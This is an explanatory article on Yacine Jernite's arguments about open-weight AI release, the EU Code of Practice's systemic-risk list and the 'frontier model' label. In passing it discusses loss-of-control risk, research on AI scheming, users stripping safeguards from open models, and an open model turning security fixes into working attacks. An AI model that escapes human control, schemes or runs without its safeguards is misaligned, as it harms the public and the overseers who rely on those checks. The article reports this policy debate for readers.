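# Yacine Jernite's critique of closed models and frontier-risk safety framings

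## Who Jernite is and what he argued up to mid-2024

Yacine Jernite is a machine learning researcher who heads the Machine Learning and Society team at Hugging Face, the main online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Since 2023 he has argued, in posts, talks and co-written papers, that AI safety policy focuses on the wrong dangers. He says policy centred on speculative catastrophes and a few corporate-controlled models favours the largest companies, keeps outsiders from checking those companies' claims, and draws effort away from harms already happening. His opponents, many of them AI governance researchers, reply that some models will be too dangerous to release openly, because nobody can take a model back once people have downloaded it.

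Jernite specialises in how developers collect, document and govern data. According to his Tech Policy Press author page, he worked on language modelling and medical uses of machine learning during his doctorate at New York University, then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Meta's AI laboratory. At Hugging Face he helped coordinate the data work of BigScience, a large research collaboration that released the multilingual language model BLOOM in 2022.

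His employer, Hugging Face, has a commercial interest in the outcome of this argument. TIME described it as a for-profit platform and listed Salesforce among its investors when introducing an interview with its chief executive, Clément Delangue. A rule against publishing models would take away much of what the platform exists to host. That is a reason to read the company's own risk estimates with some care, though it does not settle whether any particular argument is sound.

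### Why release became a safety question

A foundation model is a large machine learning system that developers can adapt to many different tasks. Training produces the model's weights, a long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through an app or a programming interface. "Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, a term Jernite would later dispute. Restricted releases fall between open and closed, with the developer giving access in stages or only to people it has vetted.

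*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which Jernite wrote with 24 co-authors, lists five differences between open-weight and closed models. More people can use an open-weight model, and they can alter it more deeply, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). They can also run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone. The developer cannot withdraw the model or see what people do with it. These properties help a hospital that wants to keep patient records in the building, but they also help someone who wants to remove a filter against sexual images.

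Worries about misuse predate 2023. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, because it feared large-scale disinformation. It found no evidence of misuse during the rollout. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released openly in August 2022. Users easily got round its filters, and pornography made with it soon spread online, some of it resembling real people who had never consented. In March 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers under a non-commercial licence, and the weights leaked almost at once. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objecting to how the company had released it.

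By then several leading laboratories had stopped publishing weights, partly because they worried about misuse and partly to protect themselves from competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude 2 only through their own interfaces, while Meta released Llama 2 openly in July 2023. Lawmakers in Brussels were also deciding whether the EU's AI Act should exempt open models from some of its requirements.

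### Openness as a condition of safety

At a Princeton-Stanford workshop in 2023, Jernite argued that responsible development requires openness, because nothing else can provide meaningful transparency, recourse, inclusion and rights for the people whose data goes into a model. *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2023) also records the doubts of William Isaac, a Google DeepMind researcher on another panel, who said, "It is not costless to release highly-capable systems out into the public." Isaac saw release as a gradient with drawbacks at both ends, since very open release makes a model harder to steer and very closed release leaves the wider research community knowing less.

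In October 2023 Jernite signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its 1,821 signatories include academics, activists, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, and people from Meta and Mistral, which publish open weights. The signatories called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control of foundation models is the only way to protect society from large-scale harm. They also warned that governments that rush to adopt the wrong rules could concentrate power and hurt competition.

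They also acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models and ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. But they said the same is true of proprietary technology, and that experience has repeatedly shown that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They acknowledged disagreeing among themselves about how developers should manage and release open models, so the statement contains no rule for deciding when to publish weights. It also gives no evidence for its central claim about public access and scrutiny. The most obvious evidence would come from open-source software, where public inspection of code has a long record of improving security, but the other side disputed whether that record carries over to AI models.

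### Why the software comparison might fail

The fullest case for restriction had appeared a month earlier in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a paper led from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Seger and her colleagues accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm for most software and most AI. They were concerned about models they expected soon, which would perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. They thought such models might help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They conceded that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme of these risks.

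They object to the comparison with open-source software because flaws in models are harder to fix. With ordinary open-source code, a volunteer spots the bug, someone writes a patch, and users install it, so publication tends to help defenders more than attackers. A flaw in a model is slower and more expensive to investigate, and the fix is often neither obvious nor easy to apply. Even when the developer produces a safer version, it can't make people give up the old one, and anyone exploiting the flaw has reason to keep it.

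Attackers who have a model's weights can also disable its safeguards, find weaknesses they would otherwise have missed, and fine-tune the model to add dangerous abilities. A developer that tests a model behind its own interface therefore cannot assume that the results still hold after it releases the weights. The developer also cannot undo a release that turns out to be a mistake.

Seger and colleagues wanted a rigorous risk assessment before each release of a highly capable model, including an assessment of what fine-tuning could do to it. For models that failed, they suggested other ways to get the benefits of openness, though they acknowledged that these had shortcomings: releasing in stages, giving researchers and auditors structured access, and bringing the public into decisions about AI through democratic oversight. They also wanted governments to be able to enforce safety measures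 where the stakes were high, for example through liability law or licensing. The Mozilla signatories' sharpest criticism doesn't apply to them, since they never held that proprietary control was the only path to safety. Jernite's point about outside examination does apply, because somebody has to choose the examiners under structured access, and if the developer chooses, outsiders still depend on its goodwill.

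### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor and colleagues published their paper in February 2024, partly in response to this kind of warning. They asked how much "marginal risk" a released model adds, meaning risk beyond what already exists with web search, older software or closed models. If a language model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, and the same information is on Wikipedia, the model adds little risk.

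They borrowed their six-step procedure from threat modelling in computer security. One of their examples applies it to the use of AI to search software automatically for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an intruder could exploit.

1. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers might be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. The analyst describes the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers already have an advantage, because they need one usable flaw while defenders must guard against all of them. They also have tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks.
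3. Next come existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one failure is not fatal, run the same search tools on their own systems, and pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. The analyst then looks for evidence that open weights add anything. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating vulnerability detection with an open-weight model. Closed models were not clearly safer on this point, since looking for flaws is also what honest engineers do, and a developer watching its users would struggle to tell the two apart. The authors showed ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 a piece of code with a known flaw, and both found it.
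5. The analyst asks how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems than intruders do.
6. Last, the analyst states the assumptions. This verdict assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

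On that basis, the authors judged the marginal risk low. Their judgement concerned early 2024, when Llama 2 was a prominent open-weight model, and the assumptions in the sixth step are the part most likely to become outdated as models improve. The models of 2026 are far stronger, so the judgement can't be used as current evidence about cyber misuse, though the procedure can be repeated.

The procedure did not always favour openness. Jernite and his co-authors also applied it to sexual images altered to show real people without their consent, and found considerable marginal risk. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open-weight image models made them much easier for people with no skill to produce, and users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person. Because many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, the co-authors saw no realistic way to stop their spread.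 They did think it feasible and warranted to crack down on distributing versions tailored to this abuse. Of their two worked examples, the more serious risk was a harm that people were already suffering. Jernite pressed much the same contrast on the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice at the end of 2024.

The authors then reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, one for each type of harm, and found the analysis incomplete in six, often with similar gaps. A 2023 study of spear-phishing, in which fraudsters send emails tailored to their victims, barely considered how well email services and operating systems already block such messages. A study of pandemic pathogens made no comparison with information already on the internet. The disinformation study showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which probably matters more. Only the study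 of computer-generated child abuse material covered every step.

The cybersecurity part of Seger and colleagues' paper was among the six. Kapoor and colleagues objected that it described malware creation very broadly, identified no clear attackers, and offered no evidence that open-weight models had contributed to any incident. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show on its own that open release has raised the risk.

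This criticism is fair, but it answers only part of Seger and colleagues' case. They had made a forecast and acknowledged that the models of the day probably fell short of the worst dangers, so a lack of incidents in early 2024 is not evidence for or against it. The two groups disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues wanted governments to impose heavy compliance costs on open developers only with sufficient justification. Seger and colleagues wanted caution first because release is irreversible, which both groups accepted. Waiting for evidence is a poor policy if the evidence would be a catastrophe. But a warning with no identified attacker and no baseline could justify restricting almost any technology, and the six steps help guard against that.

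Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method cannot weigh the benefits of release against its risks or handle dangers that nobody has thought of yet. They excluded what they called "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote, so the paper offers no argument against fears of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

### Beyond the weights

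Published weights do not give outsiders everything they need to check a model, and the co-written paper was more guarded on this point than Jernite had been at the workshop. Kapoor and colleagues noted that weights make some kinds of transparency possible but do not guarantee any, and that they do not show where the data came from, who labelled it or how much energy the training used.

Jernite spoke about data transparency on 22 February 2024, as one of four expert speakers at a public briefing of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US government. NAIAC's *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024) records that the committee's working group wanted to know what minimum standard of data transparency should apply to model developers. In his opening statement, which he posted on the Hugging Face blog as *Policy Questions Blog 1*, Jernite proposed that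 developers should at least disclose which data sources go into which of their datasets. He thought this would not be enough for full accountability, but that other forms of regulation would need it. In a longer post, *Training Data Transparency in AI*, he justified disclosure by arguing that an AI system is above all a representation of its training data, so people who want to govern the system have to know what the data contains.

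In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, also asked for comments on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. NTIA (2024) reported more than 300 comments. The March submission from Hugging Face (2024) cites the marginal-risk paper and Jernite's posts on data. Irene Solaiman, who led the company's global policy work, uploaded the file, but it names no individual author or signatory, so its position can be attributed to the company but not to Jernite personally.

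## His objection to the EU's list of systemic risks, December 2024 to 2025

Jernite's fullest written statement of his critique concerns the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of such models. Developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety or society that arise from a model's high-impact capabilities. The Act does not specify how. European standards bodies would normally supply the detail, but that can take years, as Soder and Prović explain in *From Code to Compliance* (2025), and the duties were due to begin in August 2025. The Code supplies the detail until the standards are ready.

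Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and according to the European Commission more than 1,400 people from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders' groups and governments took part. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code has a simple way to show that it complies with the Act. One that doesn't may face closer questions from the regulator, which can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Code's list of risks therefore has considerable influence over what the largest developers test for.

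### Six categories and his objections

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six risks that every signatory with a top-tier model would have to treat as systemic. Jernite responded in December 2024 with a post on the Hugging Face blog, *EU AI Act* (2024). In his announcement, *Policy Thoughts in the EU AI Act Implementation*, he says he wrote the post himself, drawing on a response he had submitted with Bruna Trevelin and another co-author. He liked much of the draft, especially its transparency rules, and objected mainly to the list of risks.

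| Risk | The draft's description | Jernite's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Offensive capabilities, such as finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities | Based on a specific kind of harm, but hard to connect to anything measurable in a model outside a particular use |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Science that helps people develop, acquire or use them | Recent research showed this was still a remote concern |
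| Loss of control | Inability to control powerful autonomous models | Speculative, with no clear definition or account of how the harm would happen |
| Automated AI research | Faster AI development, with possibly unpredictable results | Not a risk in itself, at most something that makes other risks worse |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale persuasion or disinformation, for example around elections | Too dependent on context for anyone to evaluate or reduce in the model alone |
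| Large-scale discrimination | Illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies | The same objection as for cyber offence |

His complaint about loss of control was fair to that draft, whose description of the risk did little more than restate its name. He also thought the list "nearly entirely misses" the most likely source of large-scale harm, which he took to be companies deploying immature systems everywhere without intending harm. That was slightly overstated, since Oliver and colleagues did mention major accidents and large-scale privacy violations, and they counted bias and unreliability among the possible causes of systemic risk. But signatories had to assess the six listed risks and could choose to leave out accidents and privacy.

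### The argument behind the objections

Jernite also made a more general argument about who gains from a list like this one. His argument combines factual claims with predictions about how companies will respond to incentives.

1. **A few large developers chose and defined the categories.** Several of them had already published safety frameworks on the same topics, so Jernite assumed that drafters looking for agreement would find it easiest to start there. The overlap is a fact. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that all cover biological and chemical weapons. The drafters' motive is Jernite's guess. They themselves cited the Act's instruction to take account of international approaches.
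2. **Scientists do not agree on how to define or measure these risks.** This is also a factual claim, and it is strongest for loss of control. Even in February 2026, the safety report found no agreement on which capabilities a model would need to escape human control, or at what level.
3. **Large companies can comply anyway.** They can pay staff to produce evaluations under requirements that Jernite called "more dependent on performance than on results". Small and open developers rely on methods that the whole field shares, and the field can't share a method for measuring something it hasn't defined. This step is about resources and incentives. It is plausible, but Jernite gave no example of a small developer caught in this position.
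4. **Outsiders cannot test the claims.** Developers often work from elaborate scenarios and disclose too little for anyone else to prove them wrong. This is a factual claim about what companies publish.
5. **Likelier harms go short of attention.** A company with a limited safety budget will spend it on the risks the regulator names. This is a prediction about incentives, and Jernite offered no figures on how companies divide their budgets.

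Hugging Face's commercial interest might explain Jernite's point about small developers, but not his whole complaint, because groups that don't host models made a similar one. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights organisation, told the drafters that their list favoured theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood over existing, well-evidenced risks to fundamental rights.

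### His alternative list

Jernite proposed three categories organised by how the harm comes about. The first is inappropriate deployment in critical settings, such as failures in AI-generated code that cause a global outage, or several public services that use AI all failing the same group of people. The second is information security at scale, such as commercial models that absorb so much personal data that a foreign military can exploit them for intelligence. The third is abuse that AI makes far easier to scale, such as a hacker searching terabytes of stolen files for passwords and weaknesses. The third overlaps heavily with cyber offence, so his list differed less from the draft than it first appears.

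In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and Jernite used the outage to illustrate the scale of harm he had in mind. A similar outage could occur if a supplier used a general-purpose model to write part of a program that runs on hospital and airline computers, and ordinary testing missed a mistake in the code. Jernite did not work through such a case in detail, but his proposed remedies suggest who would need what information to prevent it.

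- The supplier would need to know how often the model makes mistakes in this kind of code, which a general programming score won't tell it. It would also need enough access to test the model inside its own product.
- Independent researchers would need early information about the model's design, so that they could build tools to check its output. Jernite wanted more research on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what its specification requires.
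- The hospitals and airlines would need to know which of their systems depend on the same model, because one shared weakness could bring down many of them together.
- The model's developer would need reports of failures from the supplier, since it can't otherwise see what happens to the code after installation.

His proposal is practical because the companies involved already have much of this information, so requiring them to disclose it could accomplish a lot. He wanted bodies outside the companies, such as the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office, to direct the research, with developers supplying information and applying the results.

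However, Jernite cited no large outage caused by AI-written code. He reasoned from ordinary software failures, much as people worried about biological weapons reason from past pandemics and weapons programmes. The mechanism behind an outage is far more familiar than that behind loss of control, but his risks differ from the draft's only in degree.

### What usable access requires

The supplier and the researchers in this example both need access to the model, and published weights alone may not give them that. In February 2025, Jernite co-wrote a paper on this problem, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025), with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an organisation best known for its warnings about catastrophic risk, and five others. The paper distinguishes between releasing part of an AI system and making it accessible, which means that people can use it. It divides access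 into resourcing (the computers and money a user needs), technical usability (matters such as interfaces and the ability to fine-tune the model) and utility (how much people can do with what they receive). Thin documentation, for example, can limit research even when anyone can download the weights.

In early 2025, a poorly funded researcher could often query a closed model more easily than they could run a leading open-weight one. To run a compressed version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on its own machines, a lab needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Running the model at its original precision raised the cost to about $300,000. DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model from China, needed about $256,000 of chips. OpenAI's closed GPT-4 cost $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input. Renting computers makes an open-weight model more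 affordable, and some small models run on a laptop.

This complicates the case for openness as a route to external scrutiny. The people who can examine open weights are mainly those with the necessary hardware and documentation. These barriers also affect misuse. High running costs can put off a malicious user, while a simple chat window helps one with no technical skill, whether or not the weights are public. Solaiman and colleagues state that authorship does not mean endorsing every part of the paper, so the paper doesn't show that Jernite and Hendrycks agree about which risks matter most.

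### Hugging Face's comments on the third draft

By March 2025 the drafters had cut the compulsory list to four risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (counted as one risk), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. They had moved discrimination to an optional list. CDT objected to that change in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), noting that the Act itself mentions both discrimination and privacy.

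Hugging Face responded with *EU AI Act* (2025). It continues the argument of Jernite's December post, but it appeared under the account name "frimelle" and names no authors, so its claims should be attributed to the company rather than to him. Hugging Face praised the Code for requiring developers to explain how they decide that a risk is acceptable, for taking account of past incidents in its evidence standards, and for sparing developers needless repeat tests on models derived from other models. It also welcomed a process for updating the Code regularly, because companies could then deal with immediate problems instead of guessing what AI would look like years ahead.

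The company accepted cyber offence as "by far the most concrete" of the four risks. Developers can measure a model's hacking ability against specific, plausible attacks, and the company expected collaboration to make testing affordable for small developers. Jernite had been more sceptical three months earlier, when he doubted how well the category related to measurable features of a model.

Hugging Face rejected the other three as compulsory categories. On biological weapons, it quoted a recent study that found no immediate risk from current language models or specialised biological tools. On manipulation, it saw no convincing evidence that more capable models played a major part in online misinformation, and it objected that developers would decide for themselves what counted as "harmful" or as "manipulation", when their commercial interests might conflict with public health. It wrote that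 loss of control was closer to "a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard, a claim later tested by the July 2026 attack on the company. In a footnote, Hugging Face dismissed most of the supporting research as the work of companies that profit when their models seem powerful, and complained that outsiders could not examine the systems those companies had tested.

As a compromise, the company proposed moving the three risks to the optional list until the Code's next review in two years. Larger developers could then continue their research, and smaller ones would not have to prove diligence against a standard that did not exist. The company also complained that this draft discouraged developers from sharing evaluation results, and that information about energy use and personal data would now go only to public authorities. These complaints support its case better than the science-fiction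 remark because they hold no matter how likely the catastrophes are.

### Precaution and the number of companies covered

The drafters responded to the lack of evidence with precaution. In the first draft, they had asked for stricter measures against "uncertain risks of severe harm". The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applied the precautionary principle in particular to risks that science cannot yet fully assess. The drafters noted that some harms move faster than the response to them and are difficult or impossible to reverse. As in the dispute over open release, waiting for incidents is risky when the first could be a catastrophe.

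This is a good answer to the complaint that scientists lack a consensus, but not to the complaint about external scrutiny. Scrutiny matters more when evidence is limited, because there is less to constrain a company's judgement.

The EU's defenders also argued that the duties would fall on very few developers. In December 2024 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the number at "a handful of companies", and by March 2025 the official estimate was 5 to 15. Hugging Face replied that small, focused teams were increasingly building systems as good as the best, partly by using open models and data. It added that the draft mostly made treatment proportionate to the risk, not the developer's size.

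Soder and Prović noticed a gap between the estimate and the Act's test, which presumes that a model belongs in the top tier if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. About 33 models passed that threshold in mid-2025. The official estimate might still have been right, because it was a count of companies, and one company can own several of the models. Training on that scale is expensive, which limits how many small developers the rules can reach. The Commission therefore had the stronger argument about the direct cost of compliance. Hugging Face's worry about concentration is harder to dismiss, because many smaller teams build on open models released by companies large enough to be covered.

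### The final Code of July 2025

The final Code kept all four compulsory risks, so Hugging Face's compromise failed. Samwald and colleagues did define loss of control properly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2026 safety report uses a narrower definition, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. Jernite's complaint about unclear definitions was therefore still partly valid more than a year later.

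Other changes were closer to what he had asked for. Automated AI research was no longer listed as a risk of its own but as a possible source of other risks, as he had said it should be. When signatories look for systemic risks, they must now also consider a long list of further examples, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, discrimination, privacy violations, sexual images made without consent, and concentration of power. In the first draft, considering anything beyond the six had been optional. Each signatory still judges whether any of these further risks is systemic for its own model, so it could consider mass outages, decide that they do not qualify, and go no further. It has to assess the four compulsory risks in every case.

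Small and medium-sized companies can follow simplified procedures. The Code also gives outsiders a larger role than Jernite might have expected from the first draft. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models after release, including versions with few safety restrictions. They don't have to give this access if a similarly safe model is already available to evaluators. They must not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find. The companies still write the criteria for selecting evaluators, but they have to publish them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying rules.

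### Biological misuse since 2025

Later evidence has weakened Jernite's objection most for biological weapons, though that evidence is mixed. The 2026 safety report describes an OpenAI model that outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. During 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. In an Anthropic study, people using a model without safeguards did substantially better on tasks related to acquiring such a weapon than people with only the internet. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models.

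Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the best test of practical ability, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of steps, compared with 6.6% of the others. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A later statistical analysis estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with uncertainty ranging from a modest disadvantage to a 2.6-fold gain. The trial is therefore evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule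 out a significant one.

Those models are now out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the AI had often given them wrong advice, including the wrong pieces of DNA to order. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. The novices' lack of hands-on skill therefore only partly explains the poor results, and a trial with current models might well turn out differently. An international group of experts had also warned in April that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

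Jernite could reasonably call the risk remote in December 2024, given the studies available then. But the Code also had to cover the models of the following years, and under his three categories no one would have had to check for biological misuse. Hugging Face's proposal to leave the subject optional for two years would have kept it optional into 2027.

The most recent cases support both sides. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and notes that the company acted voluntarily, with no legal safeguards behind it. Anthropic could intervene only because the scientists were using a closed model on its own service.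 But the public account of what they were doing comes from Anthropic, and Jernite had objected to this kind of dependence on a developer's word.

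## His case against the "frontier" label, late 2025 to early 2026

Once the EU's Code was final, Jernite turned to the term "frontier model" itself. He argued that the label misleads in *Bigger, Better, and Shinier* (Jernite, 2026), a talk he gave on 6 February 2026 at the NYU-KAIST Summit on Building Governance Infrastructure for Frontier AI. The subtitle on his slides refers to the "misdirection" of frontier models.

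### One frontier or several

Jernite thinks talk of a single frontier implies that bigger is better and that AI development belongs in a few places. He preferred "advanced AI", "flagship models" or "very large models", and he listed other frontiers with different leaders. He named Alibaba's Qwen-Coder-Next for training cost, saying its base model cost under $1.5 million to train. He named OLMo and SmolLM, which Hugging Face itself makes, for transparency, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for its own scientific domain.

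The usual evidence for a single frontier is a chart of benchmark scores in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI take turns in first place. Jernite objected that companies run many of these tests privately, under conditions they don't disclose, and that test questions can leak into training data. He also doubted that the scores measure a single ability, and showed the separate results for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, under the heading "no unified 'capabilities'". He asked whether a score achieved with an unlimited budget for running the model is relevant to regulators' questions.

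His next step was that cheap open models are catching up on these same benchmarks. He had two striking examples, and both need qualifying.

The first is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models drew wide attention in January 2025. "6M$ will get you close!" he wrote. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, where the company estimated that the chip time for the final training run cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental rate. That estimate left out earlier research and trial runs, as well as the further training that turned V3 into R1, the reasoning model behind most of the excitement. Six million dollars might therefore be enough to repeat a known training method, but not to develop a new one.

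The second is VibeThinker, from the Chinese social media company Weibo. It has 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for a personal device, and Jernite put it at the level of Claude 4 on maths and coding. That is good evidence that some hard, well-defined tasks no longer need a huge model, but it is little evidence of general ability, such as recalling obscure facts or carrying out a long job with vague instructions. Jernite limited the claim to "individual benchmarks", but he had just argued that scores don't measure a single capability. If so, matching a large model on two kinds of test can't show that small models are catching up in general.

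### User data as the lasting advantage

Jernite took from Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) the puzzle of why customers keep paying for closed models if open ones score nearly as well and cost less. He wrote that people spend over $25 billion extra on proprietary models with equal benchmark scores. The figure estimates what customers could have saved in 2025 by switching to open models that were cheaper and scored at least as well. Nagle and Yue extrapolated it to the whole market from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a paper Jernite worked on, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter to measure use because its users and its choice of models are too limited. The $25 billion is best read as a rough sign that a large gap exists.

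Jernite acknowledged that brand trust and market power explain some of it. He thought another likely reason was that closed models handle more kinds of work. Benchmarks cover particular uses, while the big American companies collect data about all the others. A company releases a product, sees what people ask of it and where it fails, and trains the next model on what it learned. The better model then attracts more users. A rival with the same benchmark score but few users lacks this data, and one without enough computing power couldn't make full use of it anyway.

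His best example is Cursor, a code editor that began as a "wrapper" around other companies' models and later trained its own. Its history suggests that usage data is valuable, but also that a newcomer can acquire some.

Jernite derived three incentives from this cycle:

- Companies will gather as much user data as they can and keep it to themselves. Here he cited a study of AI developers' privacy policies and a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology on the race for revenue.
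- They will push users towards less safe or less suitable uses, because new uses bring new data. He pointed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoting GPT-5 for healthcare before the company announced ChatGPT Health, and to coding agents and laptop assistants that ship with extensive access switched on by default.
- They will overstate what their systems can do, including how dangerous they are. His examples were middle managers who have to feign success with AI, a US Federal Trade Commission crackdown on deceptive AI claims, and *Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper that compares research on AI "scheming" with the discredited attempts to teach apes language.

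The third incentive matters most to his wider critique, since it would explain why large developers promote the risk categories he had objected to in Brussels. It also has the least support. Only the ape paper concerns exaggerated danger, since the examples of the managers and the crackdown are about exaggerated usefulness. The paper criticises researchers' methods, which can be poor without any commercial motive. A company selling to hospitals or banks also has reasons to play down danger.

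This is also in tension with his earlier case for openness. Published weights don't include the record of how people use a model, so if the advantage lies in that record, a rule that favoured open release would do little about it. Jernite's closing advice was to look at data, computing power and the stories companies tell, and he proposed no specific rule.

### Who gained and lost among open models

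*Economies of Open Intelligence*, from December 2025, examines concentration among open models. Four of its nine authors, including Jernite as a senior adviser, worked at Hugging Face. The paper draws on the company's internal download logs, and the authors published the dataset so that others could check their work.

Longpre and colleagues counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. For their main comparisons, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because old software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses.

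They measured concentration in two ways. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared market shares. It is 0.1 when ten developers each have a tenth of the downloads and 1 when one developer has them all, and it mostly reflects the shares of the largest developers. The Gini coefficient measures inequality across all developers, including small ones, and runs from 0, when all have equal shares, towards 1.

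| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta and OpenAI together | 40–60% | Marginal |
| All companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Users with no affiliation | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Models with published training data | 79.3% | 39.8% |

Concentration fell sharply after Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 and thousands of hobbyists began adapting it, but it started to rise again in 2025. Chinese developers took 17.1% of downloads in the latest year, against 15.8% for American ones. Two of the Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, together had 14%. Groups that compress or repackage other people's models accounted for over 22%.

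More people now publish models, but the last row of the table shows that outsiders can see the training data for a much smaller share of what people download. This is awkward for anyone who values openness as a way to enable scrutiny.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use, as the paper acknowledges. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, and a hobbyist can download fifty models without running any. Closed models have no downloads, so the paper can't show whether open models are gaining on them. It instead cites Nagle and Yue, who found that closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Power may have spread among open developers while closed developers kept most of the market.

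### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. In October 2025, a few months before Jernite's talk, the average lag was three months. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the average lag from January 2026 onward was four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on hacking ability in October 2026.

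These figures support Jernite's claim that open models are close to closed ones, but not his statement that open models "have gone from following to catching up", since the general lag grew slightly. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes perpetual catch-up as a stable state, though he agrees with Jernite that a single number doesn't show which abilities a model has.

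The true gap is probably larger than the index suggests. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even a short lag can mean a big difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index, the source of Jernite's charts, and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60. These comparisons also exclude models that companies keep for internal use.

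Even so, those who want restrictions have a strong reply. If open models match closed ones within months, they also match them at dangerous tasks within months. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber abilities, and that users can remove their safeguards. At the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Stephen Casper of MIT reported finding about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had already tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

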